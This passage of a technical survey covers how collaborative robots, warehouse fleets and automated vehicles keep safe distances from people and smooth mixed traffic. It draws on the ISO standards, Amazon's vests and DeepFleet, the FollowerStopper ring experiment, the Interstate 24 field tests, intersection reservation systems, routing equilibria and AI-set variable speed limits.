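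Many installations use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors two areas around the robot. The robot stops when someone enters the inner area, and when someone is in the outer area, its speed increases steadily with their distance. The paper proposes tracking where people stand, mapping the places they use most, and redrawing the areas to save floor space and working time. This can reduce unnecessary stops, but the inner boundary still has to allow for someone who steps where nobody usually does.

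*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the distance rule into a safety filter. The rule usually assumes that the person approaches at constant speed. The filter assumes constant acceleration and calculates how close the person and robot could come at any moment before the robot stops. It can therefore allow for someone who is speeding up, but its assumption fails if the person's acceleration changes during that time.

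The rule's official status has changed. In February 2025, ISO published a second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and robot cells (ISO, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the new edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the material on collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066. Part 1, for robot manufacturers, now also covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a designer can't assume that everyone follows the manual. But Part 1 excludes applications on mobile platforms, and most warehouse robots are mobile.

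### People on the warehouse floor

Amazon's warehouses mostly keep people and mobile robots apart. Low robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to workstations at the edge of the floor, where people pick out the goods. A chain-link fence surrounded the robots at the site that Fortune (2019) described. The coordinator can usually plan as if nobody were inside such a fence, but it is dangerous when someone is. GlobalSpec's *Amazon cloaks warehouse workers in protective vests to prevent robot collisions* quotes the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration as finding that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and other non-routine work, when a worker may be inside the robot's space.

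Workers usually go onto a robotic warehouse floor to pick up a fallen item or clear a traffic jam. They used to mark the cells of the floor grid where they would be, and the traffic planner routed robots around those cells, according to Built In's *Safety wearable helps robots steer clear of Amazon warehouse workers*. That protects workers as long as they stay inside the marked cells. Amazon later introduced a vest, in practice a belt with braces, that signals to the robots as the worker moves. The nearest robots stop, and others slow down or change course. According to Amazon, 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vest at one Californian site, and each wearer activates an "access path" before walking onto the floor.

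GlobalSpec reports that the vests sent more than a million alerts within about a year of their introduction at more than 25 sites. That shows how often people and robots came near each other, but not how many collisions the vests prevented. The vest helps the coordinator only if the worker wears it and it works. If the planner treats a missing signal as proof that nobody is there, it will miss a worker whose vest has a flat battery. Amazon therefore also relies on training, physical barriers, procedures and the robots' on-board safety systems. A stricter design would keep a section closed from the moment someone opened its gate until that person had checked out, regardless of the vest's signal.

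A person on the floor affects many more robots than the ones that stop. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, represents the floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves, with a central coordinator assigning each robot its tasks. To make room for a worker, a planner can remove the nearby locations from the network and recalculate every path that used them. On an open floor, a robot whose path ran through the middle of a closed block three locations wide needs four extra moves, two to the side and two back. In a narrow aisle there may be no way round, so robots queue until the worker leaves. Li and colleagues simulated this kind of blockage.

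DeepFleet is a set of AI models that forecast how a fleet of robots will move, in order to spot congestion before it forms. Amazon trained the most accurate one on about 5 million robot-hours of data. Its forecasts of robots' positions over the next 60 seconds were off by an average of 8.7 metres after allowing for differences in timing, and its forecast of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%. The models receive each robot's position, heading, destination and load, along with the purpose of each location on the floor. The paper's description of the floor doesn't include people, although it lists occasional obstacles among the things that affect traffic. A worker's presence would therefore show up mainly as detours by robots.

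Amazon says DeepFleet cuts robot travel time by 10%, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. The *DeepFleet* paper doesn't support that figure, because it measures how accurate the forecasts are and describes rerouting as a possible future use of the models. Amazon also estimates a 25% improvement in productivity at its newest sites, but that figure covers several robotic systems together. Neither figure measures how much time the fleet loses by making room for people.

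By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that could pick up goods or parcels. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), reports these figures from an interview with Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business. It also reports that Vulcan, an arm that takes goods from the highest and lowest shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. About 19.4% of requests went to people before any attempt because the software could not find a workable plan. Each transfer to a person can mean another journey for the whole shelving unit, so the fleet planner has to allow for failed picks as well as for people on the floor.

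Amazon is also adding AI for the staff who supervise these sites. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Project Eluna, an AI system that helps operators make decisions. Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms announced with it, was out of use by February 2026.

The injury figures show a limit to what distance rules can achieve. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. In online posts that the researchers analysed, workers at robotic sites said the work was less exhausting but described targets that were in some cases two to three times as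 high. Carrier Management (2020) reported targets of about 100 items an hour at traditional sites and up to 400 at robotic ones.

An earlier count seems to conflict with the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. The two results may be compatible, because Greenwood's group counts an injury as non-severe if it leads to lighter duties but no missed work, and the coalition may count the same injury as serious. The years and methods also differ.

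A robot that never touches anyone can still contribute to injuries by bringing shelves faster than people can comfortably empty them. A safety envelope that limits only distances and speeds doesn't prevent this. If the coordinator's optimiser is rewarded for items picked per hour, the envelope also needs to limit the pace the optimiser can set for each worker.

### When people break the limits

All these guarantees depend on people keeping within some limit, whether on walking speed, braking or where they go without a vest. *Vision Zero* (2019), another paper on RSS, mathematically guarantees safety only if everyone on the road complies with the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than b_f.

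Suppose the rear car in the earlier example keeps a gap of 15.4 metres because it assumes that the front car won't brake harder than 4 m/s², but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car behaves exactly as RSS permits, accelerating until its response time is over, it hits the front car after 2.2 seconds, travelling 11.7 metres a second (26 miles an hour) faster than the front car.

A person who runs through a light curtain can reach the machine before it stops. ISO 13855 sets the curtain's distance from the machine at K × T + C, where K is the person's assumed speed, T is the time the machine takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a machine that stops in half a second and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 128 millimetres. With an assumed speed of 1.6 metres a second, the distance is 93 centimetres.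 A person running at 4 metres a second covers that in 0.23 seconds, while the machine is still moving. A humanoid robot may also be walking towards the person, and how fast it can stop depends on how it keeps its balance.

Designers could choose limits that nobody can physically exceed. In a factory this is often practical. If the small arm in the earlier example had to allow for a person moving at 4 metres a second instead of 1.6, it would need another 55 centimetres of space. On a road, treating every car ahead as able to stop instantly would cut the lane's capacity to 1,020 vehicles an hour. Road designers therefore rely on limits that people usually respect, and accept that some people will exceed them.

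Some designers leave out actions for which the other road user would be solely to blame in a crash. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes reachable sets that exclude such actions. This keeps traffic moving and fits the goal of never causing an accident, but it leaves the guarantee weakest for people who make serious mistakes, such as a drunk driver or a child who runs into the road. RSS's fifth rule still requires the car to avoid hitting them if it can, but doesn't guarantee that it will have room.

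The assumptions can also fail because of the machine. The robot that was allowed 1.39 metres a second at a distance of 2 metres would need 2.8 metres at that speed if its brakes had weakened from 2 to 1.5 m/s² and its reaction time had doubled to 0.2 seconds. A filter also cannot correct for something the sensors have misread. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still.

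One response is to make collisions less harmful. ISO/TS 15066 has a second method, power and force limiting, which caps a robot's speed so that contact transfers no more energy than a given part of the body can take. This suits a light arm better than a warehouse robot that can carry 567 kilograms. Another response is to measure how often the assumptions fail. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proof that detect when simulated cars depart from the model. Similar monitors on real roads could record how often drivers brake harder than b_f, giving officials evidence for changing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about the others.

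## Smoothing road traffic that is mostly driven by people

A car that keeps a safe gap also affects the traffic behind it, because drivers respond to how it speeds up and slows down. A coordinator can use this effect to influence cars that people drive. In this setting, which engineers call mixed autonomy, automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, and the coordinator commands only the automated ones. The number it needs to command differs greatly between a highway lane, a junction and a road network.

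### Jams without a bottleneck

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 people drive round a circular track, each following the car ahead. The track had no junctions or obstacles and nobody changed lanes, but the cars soon bunched together and a stop-and-go wave travelled backwards round the track. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, credit Sugiyama's group with the first experiments to show that human driving alone can cause such waves.

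The waves come from delayed reactions. By the time a driver notices that the car ahead has slowed, the gap has shrunk, so the driver has to brake a little harder than the car ahead did. The next driver brakes harder still. If each driver enlarges a dip in speed by 10%, a dip of 1 metre per second grows to 6.7 metres per second after 20 cars, which nearly stops a car that was travelling at 7 metres per second. The wave moves backwards because cars leave the slow patch at the front while others run into it from behind.

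One car can interrupt this growth by driving at the traffic's average speed. A gap opens when the car ahead speeds away and closes when that car meets the next wave. The controlled car covers the same distance in the same time with less braking, so the drivers behind it react to a smaller dip in speed. If it passes on only a tenth of the dip, and each driver behind enlarges what is left by 10%, the wave needs about 24 more cars to regain its former size.

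### The FollowerStopper rule

Stern and colleagues built a controller called FollowerStopper, which works like cruise control that starts slowing down early. It drives at a target speed U unless the gap to the car ahead is too short. Three boundaries determine what counts as too short:

Δx_k = Δx_k⁰ + (Δv₋)² / (2 d_k), for k = 1, 2, 3

Here Δv₋ is the speed at which the gap is closing, or zero if the gap is steady or growing. Δx_k⁰ is the boundary when the gap isn't closing, and d_k is a rate of deceleration. The researchers used these values:

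| Boundary | Gap not closing (Δx_k⁰) | Deceleration (d_k) | Gap closing at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx₁ | 4.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 7.5 m |
| Δx₂ | 5.25 m | 1.0 m/s² | 9.75 m |
| Δx₃ | 6.0 m | 0.5 m/s² | 15 m |

Let v be the speed of the car ahead, or U if that is lower. The speed that the controller commands depends on the gap Δx:

- Above Δx₃: U
- Between Δx₂ and Δx₃: v + (U − v) × (Δx − Δx₂) / (Δx₃ − Δx₂)
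- Between Δx₁ and Δx₂: v × (Δx − Δx₁) / (Δx₂ − Δx₁)
- At or below Δx₁: zero

Suppose the target speed is 7.5 metres a second and the car ahead is doing 4.5. The controlled car is 12 metres behind and closing at 3 metres a second. The gap is between the second boundary, 9.75 metres, and the third, 15 metres, so the commanded speed is 4.5 + 3 × 2.25/5.25, or about 5.8 metres a second, and the car slows gently while it still has room. If the gap shrank to 9 metres at the same closing speed, the commanded speed would drop to 3 metres a second, and at 7.5 metres it would be zero.

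FollowerStopper, a rule for smoothing traffic, permits shorter gaps than a strict safety filter would allow. When both cars are travelling at 7.5 metres a second, it holds its target speed with a gap of just over 6 metres. The RSS formula requires 9.5 metres under the same assumptions as the earlier 40.4-metre example. On the test track, a trained driver steered the controlled car, which ran half a car's width outside the others so that it had room to swerve. On a public road, the rule would need a separate safety envelope.

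### One controlled car in 21

The track was 260 metres round and had a single lane. In the main experiment, employees of the University of Arizona drove 20 ordinary cars, and the 21st could switch between human and automatic control of its speed. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and a device in each one logged its fuel use. A wave appeared after 79 seconds. The researchers switched FollowerStopper on at 126 seconds and then changed its target several times. In their results, speed deviation is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds during each period:

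| Period | Length | Speed deviation (m/s) | Fuel (l/100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 47 s | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 96 s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 70 s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 55 s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 68 s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
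| Target 7.5 m/s again | 48 s | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Control off | 104 s | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

With a target of 7.5 metres a second, speed deviation was 81% lower and fuel use 42.5% lower than in the uncontrolled wave, and throughput was 14% higher. At 8 metres a second the wave came back, because the controlled car's target was faster than the traffic around it, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and braking. At 6.5 metres a second it held the other cars up slightly, and throughput fell below its level in the uncontrolled wave. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of the traffic's average speed, and in this experiment someone outside the car supplied the target.

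The best figures come from a period of only 55 seconds. When the researchers went back to 7.5 metres a second, fuel use was 32% lower than in the original wave and throughput was 6% higher. Throughput was highest after they switched the controller off and a wave began to form again, so the 14% gain is a weak basis for predicting how the method would affect a road's capacity. The reductions in fuel use and hard braking are more convincing, because both improved in every controlled period and got worse when control ended.

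Two further experiments varied the method. In one, a trained driver tried to hold 14 and later 16 miles an hour, slowing down only for safety. At the higher speed, fuel use fell by 22% and throughput rose by 10%, so damping a wave doesn't require automation. In the other, a controller set the car's target speed to its average over the previous 38 seconds. With 22 cars on the track, this cut fuel use by 28%, but a second wave formed before the traffic settled, and throughput fell by 2.5%.

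The ring differs from a highway in ways that probably favour the controlled car. Nobody could change lanes, so no one could move into the gap in front of it. The researchers also told the other drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead". This stopped them from smoothing the wave themselves and made the controlled car's effect easier to isolate, but it may have produced stronger waves than ordinary driving would. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) put the number of waves in ring experiments at about seven per mile, roughly ten times what is typical on real roads.

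### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where AI now also sets speed limits. Its experiment, the MegaVanderTest, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with a central speed planner and a controller in each car.

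The speed planner ran on a server and published target speeds for each lane. It used average speeds from a commercial traffic service, which arrived once a minute but were about three minutes old. It predicted current speeds from this data, then corrected the prediction with reports that the test cars sent every second. Each target was the average speed over a stretch of road ahead. For example, if traffic is doing 60 miles an hour in the first half of a one-mile stretch and 20 in the second, the target is 40. This let a car begin slowing before its driver saw any brake lights. Where the planner found a fixed bottleneck, it lowered the targets upstream so that cars would arrive more evenly.

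On 97 of the cars, a neural network turned the target into settings for the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed or, behind a slower car, a chosen gap. The designers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a score by trial and error. The score penalised acceleration, departures from the planner's target, fuel use by the simulated cars, and gaps that were too short or too long. On the road, the network received the car's speed, the target, the current settings and a yes-or-no signal for another car within about 80 metres. It had no measurement of the gap, so the designers left collision avoidance to the cruise control.

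They also limited the network's speed setting to between 15 miles an hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73. For a car averaging 40 miles an hour, the setting could be anything from 25 to 45. Lee and colleagues give safety and social acceptability as the reasons, particularly when the network had no information about a car ahead. Because the average falls as the car slows, the rule limits how abruptly the car can slow down more than how far. That matters most to the driver behind, who can't know that the car is slowing for a wave half a mile away.

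The system also depended on the cooperation of the more than 150 hired drivers who took turns at the wheel. The controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the automation and to traffic information arriving more reliably. If the fleet made up 2% of the traffic, only about 0.8% of cars had an active controller on the first day and 1.6% on the second.

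### What happened on the open road

Before the test, the team compared in simulation 12 versions of the on-board controller, each with two versions of the planner. They looked for a combination that saved fuel in stop-and-go waves, let more cars through a bottleneck and did no harm in free-flowing traffic. In a separate simulation, one automated car following a recorded stop-and-go journey cut the fuel use of a line of cars by up to 10%, and eight automated cars in a longer line cut it by 24%. Both figures are optimistic, because the program that chose the automated cars' movements was given data on the leading car's whole journey in advance, and the simulated road had one lane.

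On the highway, 276 roadside cameras recorded traffic along about four miles. Lee and colleagues used the recordings to map fuel use but give no overall saving for the fleet. They had not expected so few cars to remove every wave, and the maps show that many remained. On the morning of 16 November, one wave weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weakened again when several more active ones arrived. This fits the theory, but Lee and colleagues call it an anecdote, and waves also grow and fade for other reasons.

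The clearest measurement comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which followed one Toyota from the fleet through a wave in the third of four lanes. The car's controller set the acceleration directly, always using the lowest of three values: the most that safety allowed, the amount needed to reach the target speed, and an amount chosen in anticipation of the car ahead. The variance of speed was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres in front. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation was about 31% lower, compared with 81% lower on the ring.

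The effect faded with distance. These figures compare the same cars in front with progressively longer stretches behind:

| Stretch behind the Toyota | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. If each car in slow traffic takes up 20 metres, that stretch of one lane holds 30 cars. Smoothing a whole lane would then take about one actively controlled car in every 30, or 3%, evenly spaced. Hayat and colleagues expected automated cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic during the test, so gaps in coverage were likely even with every controller active.

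One wave is weak evidence for such an estimate. The wave might have been weakening anyway, although it continued in another lane that had no automated car. The driver may also have done part of the smoothing. The controller could switch off when another car cut in closely, and the driver could not switch it back on below 20 miles an hour. In slow traffic the driver then followed the computer's commands by hand, while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the screen.

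Hayat and colleagues also had to decide what the Toyota should do when its radar lost the car ahead, which happened several times. They made the assumed gap between the cars grow a little at each step, so that the Toyota gradually sped up until the signal returned. Keeping the gap fixed at the last measured distance would have avoided a sudden lurch forward, but if the car ahead had been moving slowly, the Toyota would have stayed slow too. It would then have fallen too far back for the radar to find that car again, and held up the traffic behind it.

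### How much pollution the waves cause

Ji and colleagues have since used the same cameras to make a broader estimate of how much smoothing could cut emissions, covering nine weeks of weekday rush hours. From the average speeds on each short stretch of road, they reconstructed journeys through the traffic and calculated a smoother version of each. The smoother journey had the same start, end and travel time, and could never get ahead of the original or fall more than a tenth of a mile behind it. They then estimated the emissions of both versions with MOVES, a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

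The smoother journeys cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and their nitrogen oxide emissions by 29% to 36%. The percentage reductions for trucks were about twice as large, so it makes sense for a coordinator that controls only a few vehicles to start with trucks.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The calculation uses the whole journey, including waves that the vehicle hasn't yet reached, and leaves out how other drivers would respond. A gap of a tenth of a mile is nine seconds of driving at 40 miles an hour. Ji and colleagues point out that in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into large gaps, and impatient drivers tailgated the car that had left the gap. Drivers who learn to exploit cautious cars could reduce the saving further.

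Even so, the limit on the gap makes this estimate more realistic than most. Earlier studies estimated reductions in carbon dioxide of 2% to 40%, and they largely assumed that cars could keep gaps of any size. Results also depend on how emissions are estimated. Ji and colleagues list a 15% reduction for FollowerStopper, calculated with MOVES, while the devices in Stern's cars recorded a 42.5% fall in fuel use in the best period.

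### Junctions that take reservations

A few controlled cars can smooth traffic in a lane because the drivers behind have to follow them. But at a junction, drivers arrive from several directions and have no reason to follow one another. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a booking system for junctions that works best when nearly every car can make a booking.

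An approaching automated car requests a crossing by sending the junction's computer its size, lane, speed, expected arrival time and intended direction. The computer divides the junction into a grid of small squares and simulates the crossing to find which squares the car would occupy at each moment. If no earlier booking conflicts, the computer confirms the request. Otherwise it rejects it, and the car slows down and sends another. The computer handles requests in the order they arrive, and an automated car may not enter without a confirmed booking. When traffic is light, most cars can cross without stopping.

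The system needs precise arrival times. A car 5 metres long, travelling at 10 metres a second, occupies a square 3 metres wide for 0.8 seconds. If the car may arrive a tenth of a second early or late, the computer has to reserve the square for 1 second. For a human driver who may arrive 2 seconds early or late, it would have to reserve the square for 4.8 seconds. It would also have to reserve squares for every direction the driver might take, because drivers without the equipment can't send their plans.

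Dresner and Stone therefore keep traffic lights for human drivers. The computer rejects any booking that would conflict with traffic that has a green light, but automated cars facing a red light can still book the rest of the junction. An automated car behind a human driver at a red light can't reach the junction, so it has to wait.

How much this restricts the gains depends on the share p of cars that are automated. If they join a long queue in random order, an average of p/(1 − p) automated cars will be at the front, ahead of the first human driver. That is 0.05 cars when 5% are automated, 1 when half are, and 9 when 90% are. A share that could smooth a highway lane would achieve almost nothing here. Separate lanes for automated cars would help, but they would take road space away from everyone else.

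The pattern of the lights also has to change with the share of automated cars. Giving a green light to one lane at a time leaves most of the junction open for bookings, which suits traffic that is almost entirely automated. With many human drivers, it produces long queues, because each lane waits while all the others take their turn. An operator who switched to this pattern too early could speed up automated cars by delaying people who can't book. Someone may also drive through a red light, so an automated car with a confirmed booking still has to watch for other traffic and be ready to brake.

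### Routes for the cars that obey

A coordinator can also influence which roads in a network become congested. Human drivers generally take the route that is quickest for them, without considering the delay they cause others. The coordinator can route automated cars to reduce the total travel time of all traffic, even if those cars' passengers arrive later.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, analyse what happens when both kinds of car share the roads. Let t(f) be the travel time on a road that carries a flow of f cars, and let t′(f) be how fast that time rises with each extra car. The two kinds of car add up different costs along a route:

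- Human driver: t(f)
- Automated car: t(f) + f × t′(f)

The extra term is the delay that one more car causes to everyone else on the road. Traffic is in equilibrium when no driver can arrive sooner by changing route and no automated car can reduce total travel time by changing route alone. Yi and Wei prove that an equilibrium exists whenever travel times vary smoothly with traffic and never fall as it increases. They also prove that, for a standard family of travel-time formulas, the total flow on each road is the same in every equilibrium.

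Their main result is that adding automated cars can reduce total travel time, increase it or leave it unchanged. They derive sufficient conditions for each outcome and use three invented networks as illustrations.

In the first, a short road takes 10 minutes when empty and steadily longer as traffic increases, up to 30 minutes if everyone uses it. A long road always takes 30 minutes. Without automated cars, everyone ends up on the short road and takes 30 minutes. Automated cars take the long road to avoid delaying others on the short one. When they make up 10% of the traffic, the drivers still on the short road take 28 minutes.

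In the second network, the long road also slows down with traffic, from 20 minutes when empty to 30 when everyone uses it. Drivers spread out so that both roads take 23.3 minutes, with two thirds of them on the short road. When an automated car moves to the long road, the short road becomes slightly quicker and a human driver switches to it from the long road, so the number of cars on each road stays the same. The average travel time improves only once automated cars exceed a third of the traffic, because by then no human drivers are left on the long road to switch.

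In the third, 1,500 cars have to cross a city with two bridges. Crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes for every 1,000 cars on it. One route crosses the first bridge and then follows a 10-minute main road. Another follows a different 10-minute main road and then crosses the second bridge. A third crosses both bridges, using a short link between them to skip the main roads. A bypass avoids the city and takes 25 minutes. When all the drivers are human, 500 cars take each of the three city routes, both bridges carry 1,000 cars and every journey takes 20 minutes.

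An automated car that used one of the bridges would take 20 minutes and add 10 minutes of delay for others, so it takes the bypass. Human drivers respond by switching to the route over both bridges, until each bridge carries 1,000 cars again. If 150 cars are automated, they take 25 minutes each and nobody else arrives sooner.

The average journey in each network, in minutes, changes with the share of automated cars as follows:

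| Share of automated cars | Long road never congested | Both roads congested | Two bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| 25% | 26.3 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| 100% | 25.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

In the first network, automating the first 10% of cars provides more than a third of the possible gain, and automating more than 50% adds nothing. In the city with two bridges, a small automated fleet makes traffic worse, but full automation improves it. A trial with a few cars could therefore lead officials to overestimate or underestimate the benefit of a larger fleet.

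A central planner can fall into the same trap. Yi and Wei prove that, if each additional car slows a road by at least as much as the one before, routing the automated fleet centrally leads to the same equilibrium as letting each automated car choose its own route. That planner takes the human drivers' routes as given. A planner that first predicted how drivers would respond would leave the small fleet on the city routes, where the average stays at 20 minutes, but it would need an accurate model of human drivers and knowledge of the network's layout. Yi and Wei cite Brown and Marden's proof that any method that ignores the layout and improves travel times on some networks must worsen them on others.

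The gains also go mainly to people outside the automated cars. When half the cars in the first network are automated, human drivers take 20 minutes and passengers in automated cars still take 30. A company that runs a fleet might accept this in return for payment, but private owners could switch the planner off. The planner would then lose some of the cars its gains depend on, as the speed planner did on Interstate 24 when drivers left their controllers inactive.

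## Speed limits and power requests that people may ignore

A coordinator can influence traffic without controlling any cars, by asking drivers to change speed. It posts a limit, a price or a signal, measures how people respond, and adjusts the next one. Some people comply, some refuse and some never notice, so the system has to work at any compliance rate, which is the share of people who follow a request or instruction. Electricity companies have the same problem when they turn down air conditioners or delay car charging on a hot afternoon, because households can usually cancel the change.

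The electronic speed limits above Interstate 24 are regulatory, not advisory, according to a presentation by the State of Tennessee (2023), so drivers who exceed them are breaking the law. By contrast, a household that cancels a thermostat adjustment is using an option the programme gave it.

### What a few obedient drivers can achieve

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, trained the Nashville controllers at 5% compliance because they expected few drivers in the area to obey. In dense traffic, even a few obedient drivers can slow the rest. Suppose a share p of drivers obey, independently of one another, in a lane where nobody can pass. The chance that at least one of the k cars directly ahead of a driver is obeying is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, that is 40% for 10 cars and 64% for 20. On an open road drivers change lanes, so the effect is strongest in the thick traffic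 just upstream of a queue, where a lower limit is also most useful.

The designers then tested the trained controllers in simulation at three compliance rates. They compared the controllers with no control and with the rule Tennessee was using at the time, which posted a limit close to the slowest speed measured ahead. In the table, speed variation measures how sharply traffic slows from one sensor to the next, and the queue figures are multiples of the longest queue without control.

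| Compliance rate | Speed variation, no control | Speed variation, AI limits | Longest queue, AI limits | Longest queue, older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 100% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 4.1 times | 7.4 times |

The 5% test had heavier traffic and an extra bottleneck, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But raising compliance from half the drivers to all of them made the queues much longer and traffic no smoother. Higher compliance therefore does not always improve travel time.

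The simulation left out one way that speed limits can reduce delay. On real roads, a bottleneck often lets fewer cars through once a queue has formed, and lower limits upstream can delay that loss. Without this effect, the simulated limits could only add to the queue. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a different traffic model and reaches a much more favourable result. It estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5%, on 5.6 kilometres of the same highway. How much of that delay real signs could remove depends on how many drivers respond to them.

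### How a controller picks a limit

Each of the 67 controllers receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy at its own sensor, the same two figures from the next controller upstream, and the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is over the sensor. The controllers all use the same neural network and choose limits in turn, starting furthest downstream, so that each can slow drivers towards the limit ahead.

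The training reward adds up its three terms with these weights:

- Adaptability (weight 0.2): −10 if traffic is at or below 35 miles an hour and the limit is anything other than 30, otherwise 0.
- Safety (weight 0.3): a positive score for stepping down correctly, such as 50 before a sign showing 40. If the limit is more than 10 miles an hour above the next one, the score is −2 for every 10 miles an hour of difference.
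- Mobility (weight 0.5): (e^x − 1)/(e − 1), where x is the traffic's speed divided by 70, up to a maximum of 1.

After weighting, a controller that posts 50 in a jam loses 2 points, and one that posts 70 just before a sign showing 50 loses 1.2. The mobility term is worth at most 0.5, so keeping traffic fast can't make up for either mistake. That term also depends on how fast cars actually go. When only 5% of drivers obey, a low limit slows traffic only a little, so the mobility term probably did little to limit how often the controllers posted low limits. Posting them as often would delay people more if most drivers obeyed, as the longer queues in the table suggest.

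### Masks and safety guards

US road-sign rules allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 miles an hour from one sign to the next where traffic is slowing. Penalties in training discourage forbidden limits but can't rule them out, so the designers enforce the rule with a mask, which removes forbidden options before the network chooses. If the next sign shows 40, the controller can pick only 30, 40 or 50.

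Three safety guards then check the result. The speed-matching guard corrects extreme limits that differ too much from the speed of traffic. For example, if a controller chooses 30 while cars are doing 44, the guard raises the limit to 50, provided the next sign allows it. Another guard caps the limit at the legal maximum for the stretch, or at a lower maximum if staff have set one. The last guard removes isolated jumps, so it would change consecutive signs showing 30, 60 and 50 to 30, 50 and 50.

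Zhang and colleagues report that the guards changed only about 2% of decisions in the first six months after the launch on 8 March 2024, a period with about 34 million decisions. That figure excludes signs with a maximum below 70, where a guard has to change the decision whenever the road is clear. With those signs included, the guards changed 19% of decisions westbound and 13% eastbound. Even without them, the guards changed 7% of westbound and 13.5% of eastbound decisions at peak hours, when the limits mattered most, mainly to bring the limits closer to the speed of traffic.

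### Earlier and more accurate warnings

A low limit warns drivers that traffic ahead is slow. Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as correct if a sign showed 30 when a car passing it would drop below 30 miles an hour before the next sign. They tested this on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using the roadside cameras that had recorded the 100-vehicle test. The AI gave the warning in 88.6% of cases where drivers needed one, compared with 74.4% for the older rule, which ran in the background without controlling the signs. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

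When Zhang and colleagues checked the AI against the same radar sensors that it uses to make decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98%. Cameras revealed slow patches that the radar had averaged away, and put the true rate at 88.6%. Giving the AI camera data instead of radar data would have raised the true rate to 94%, so better sensors could prevent about half of the missed warnings.

The AI also reacts faster to unexpected jams. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 of them by hand on charts of traffic speed from January to June 2024. On average, the AI lowered the limits within a minute of a jam starting, while the older rule took 2.15 minutes. The traffic centre also recorded 337 of these jams, more than nine minutes after they started. Some staff now treat an unusual drop in the limits as a sign of a crash and check the nearby cameras.

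### Did the signs prevent crashes?

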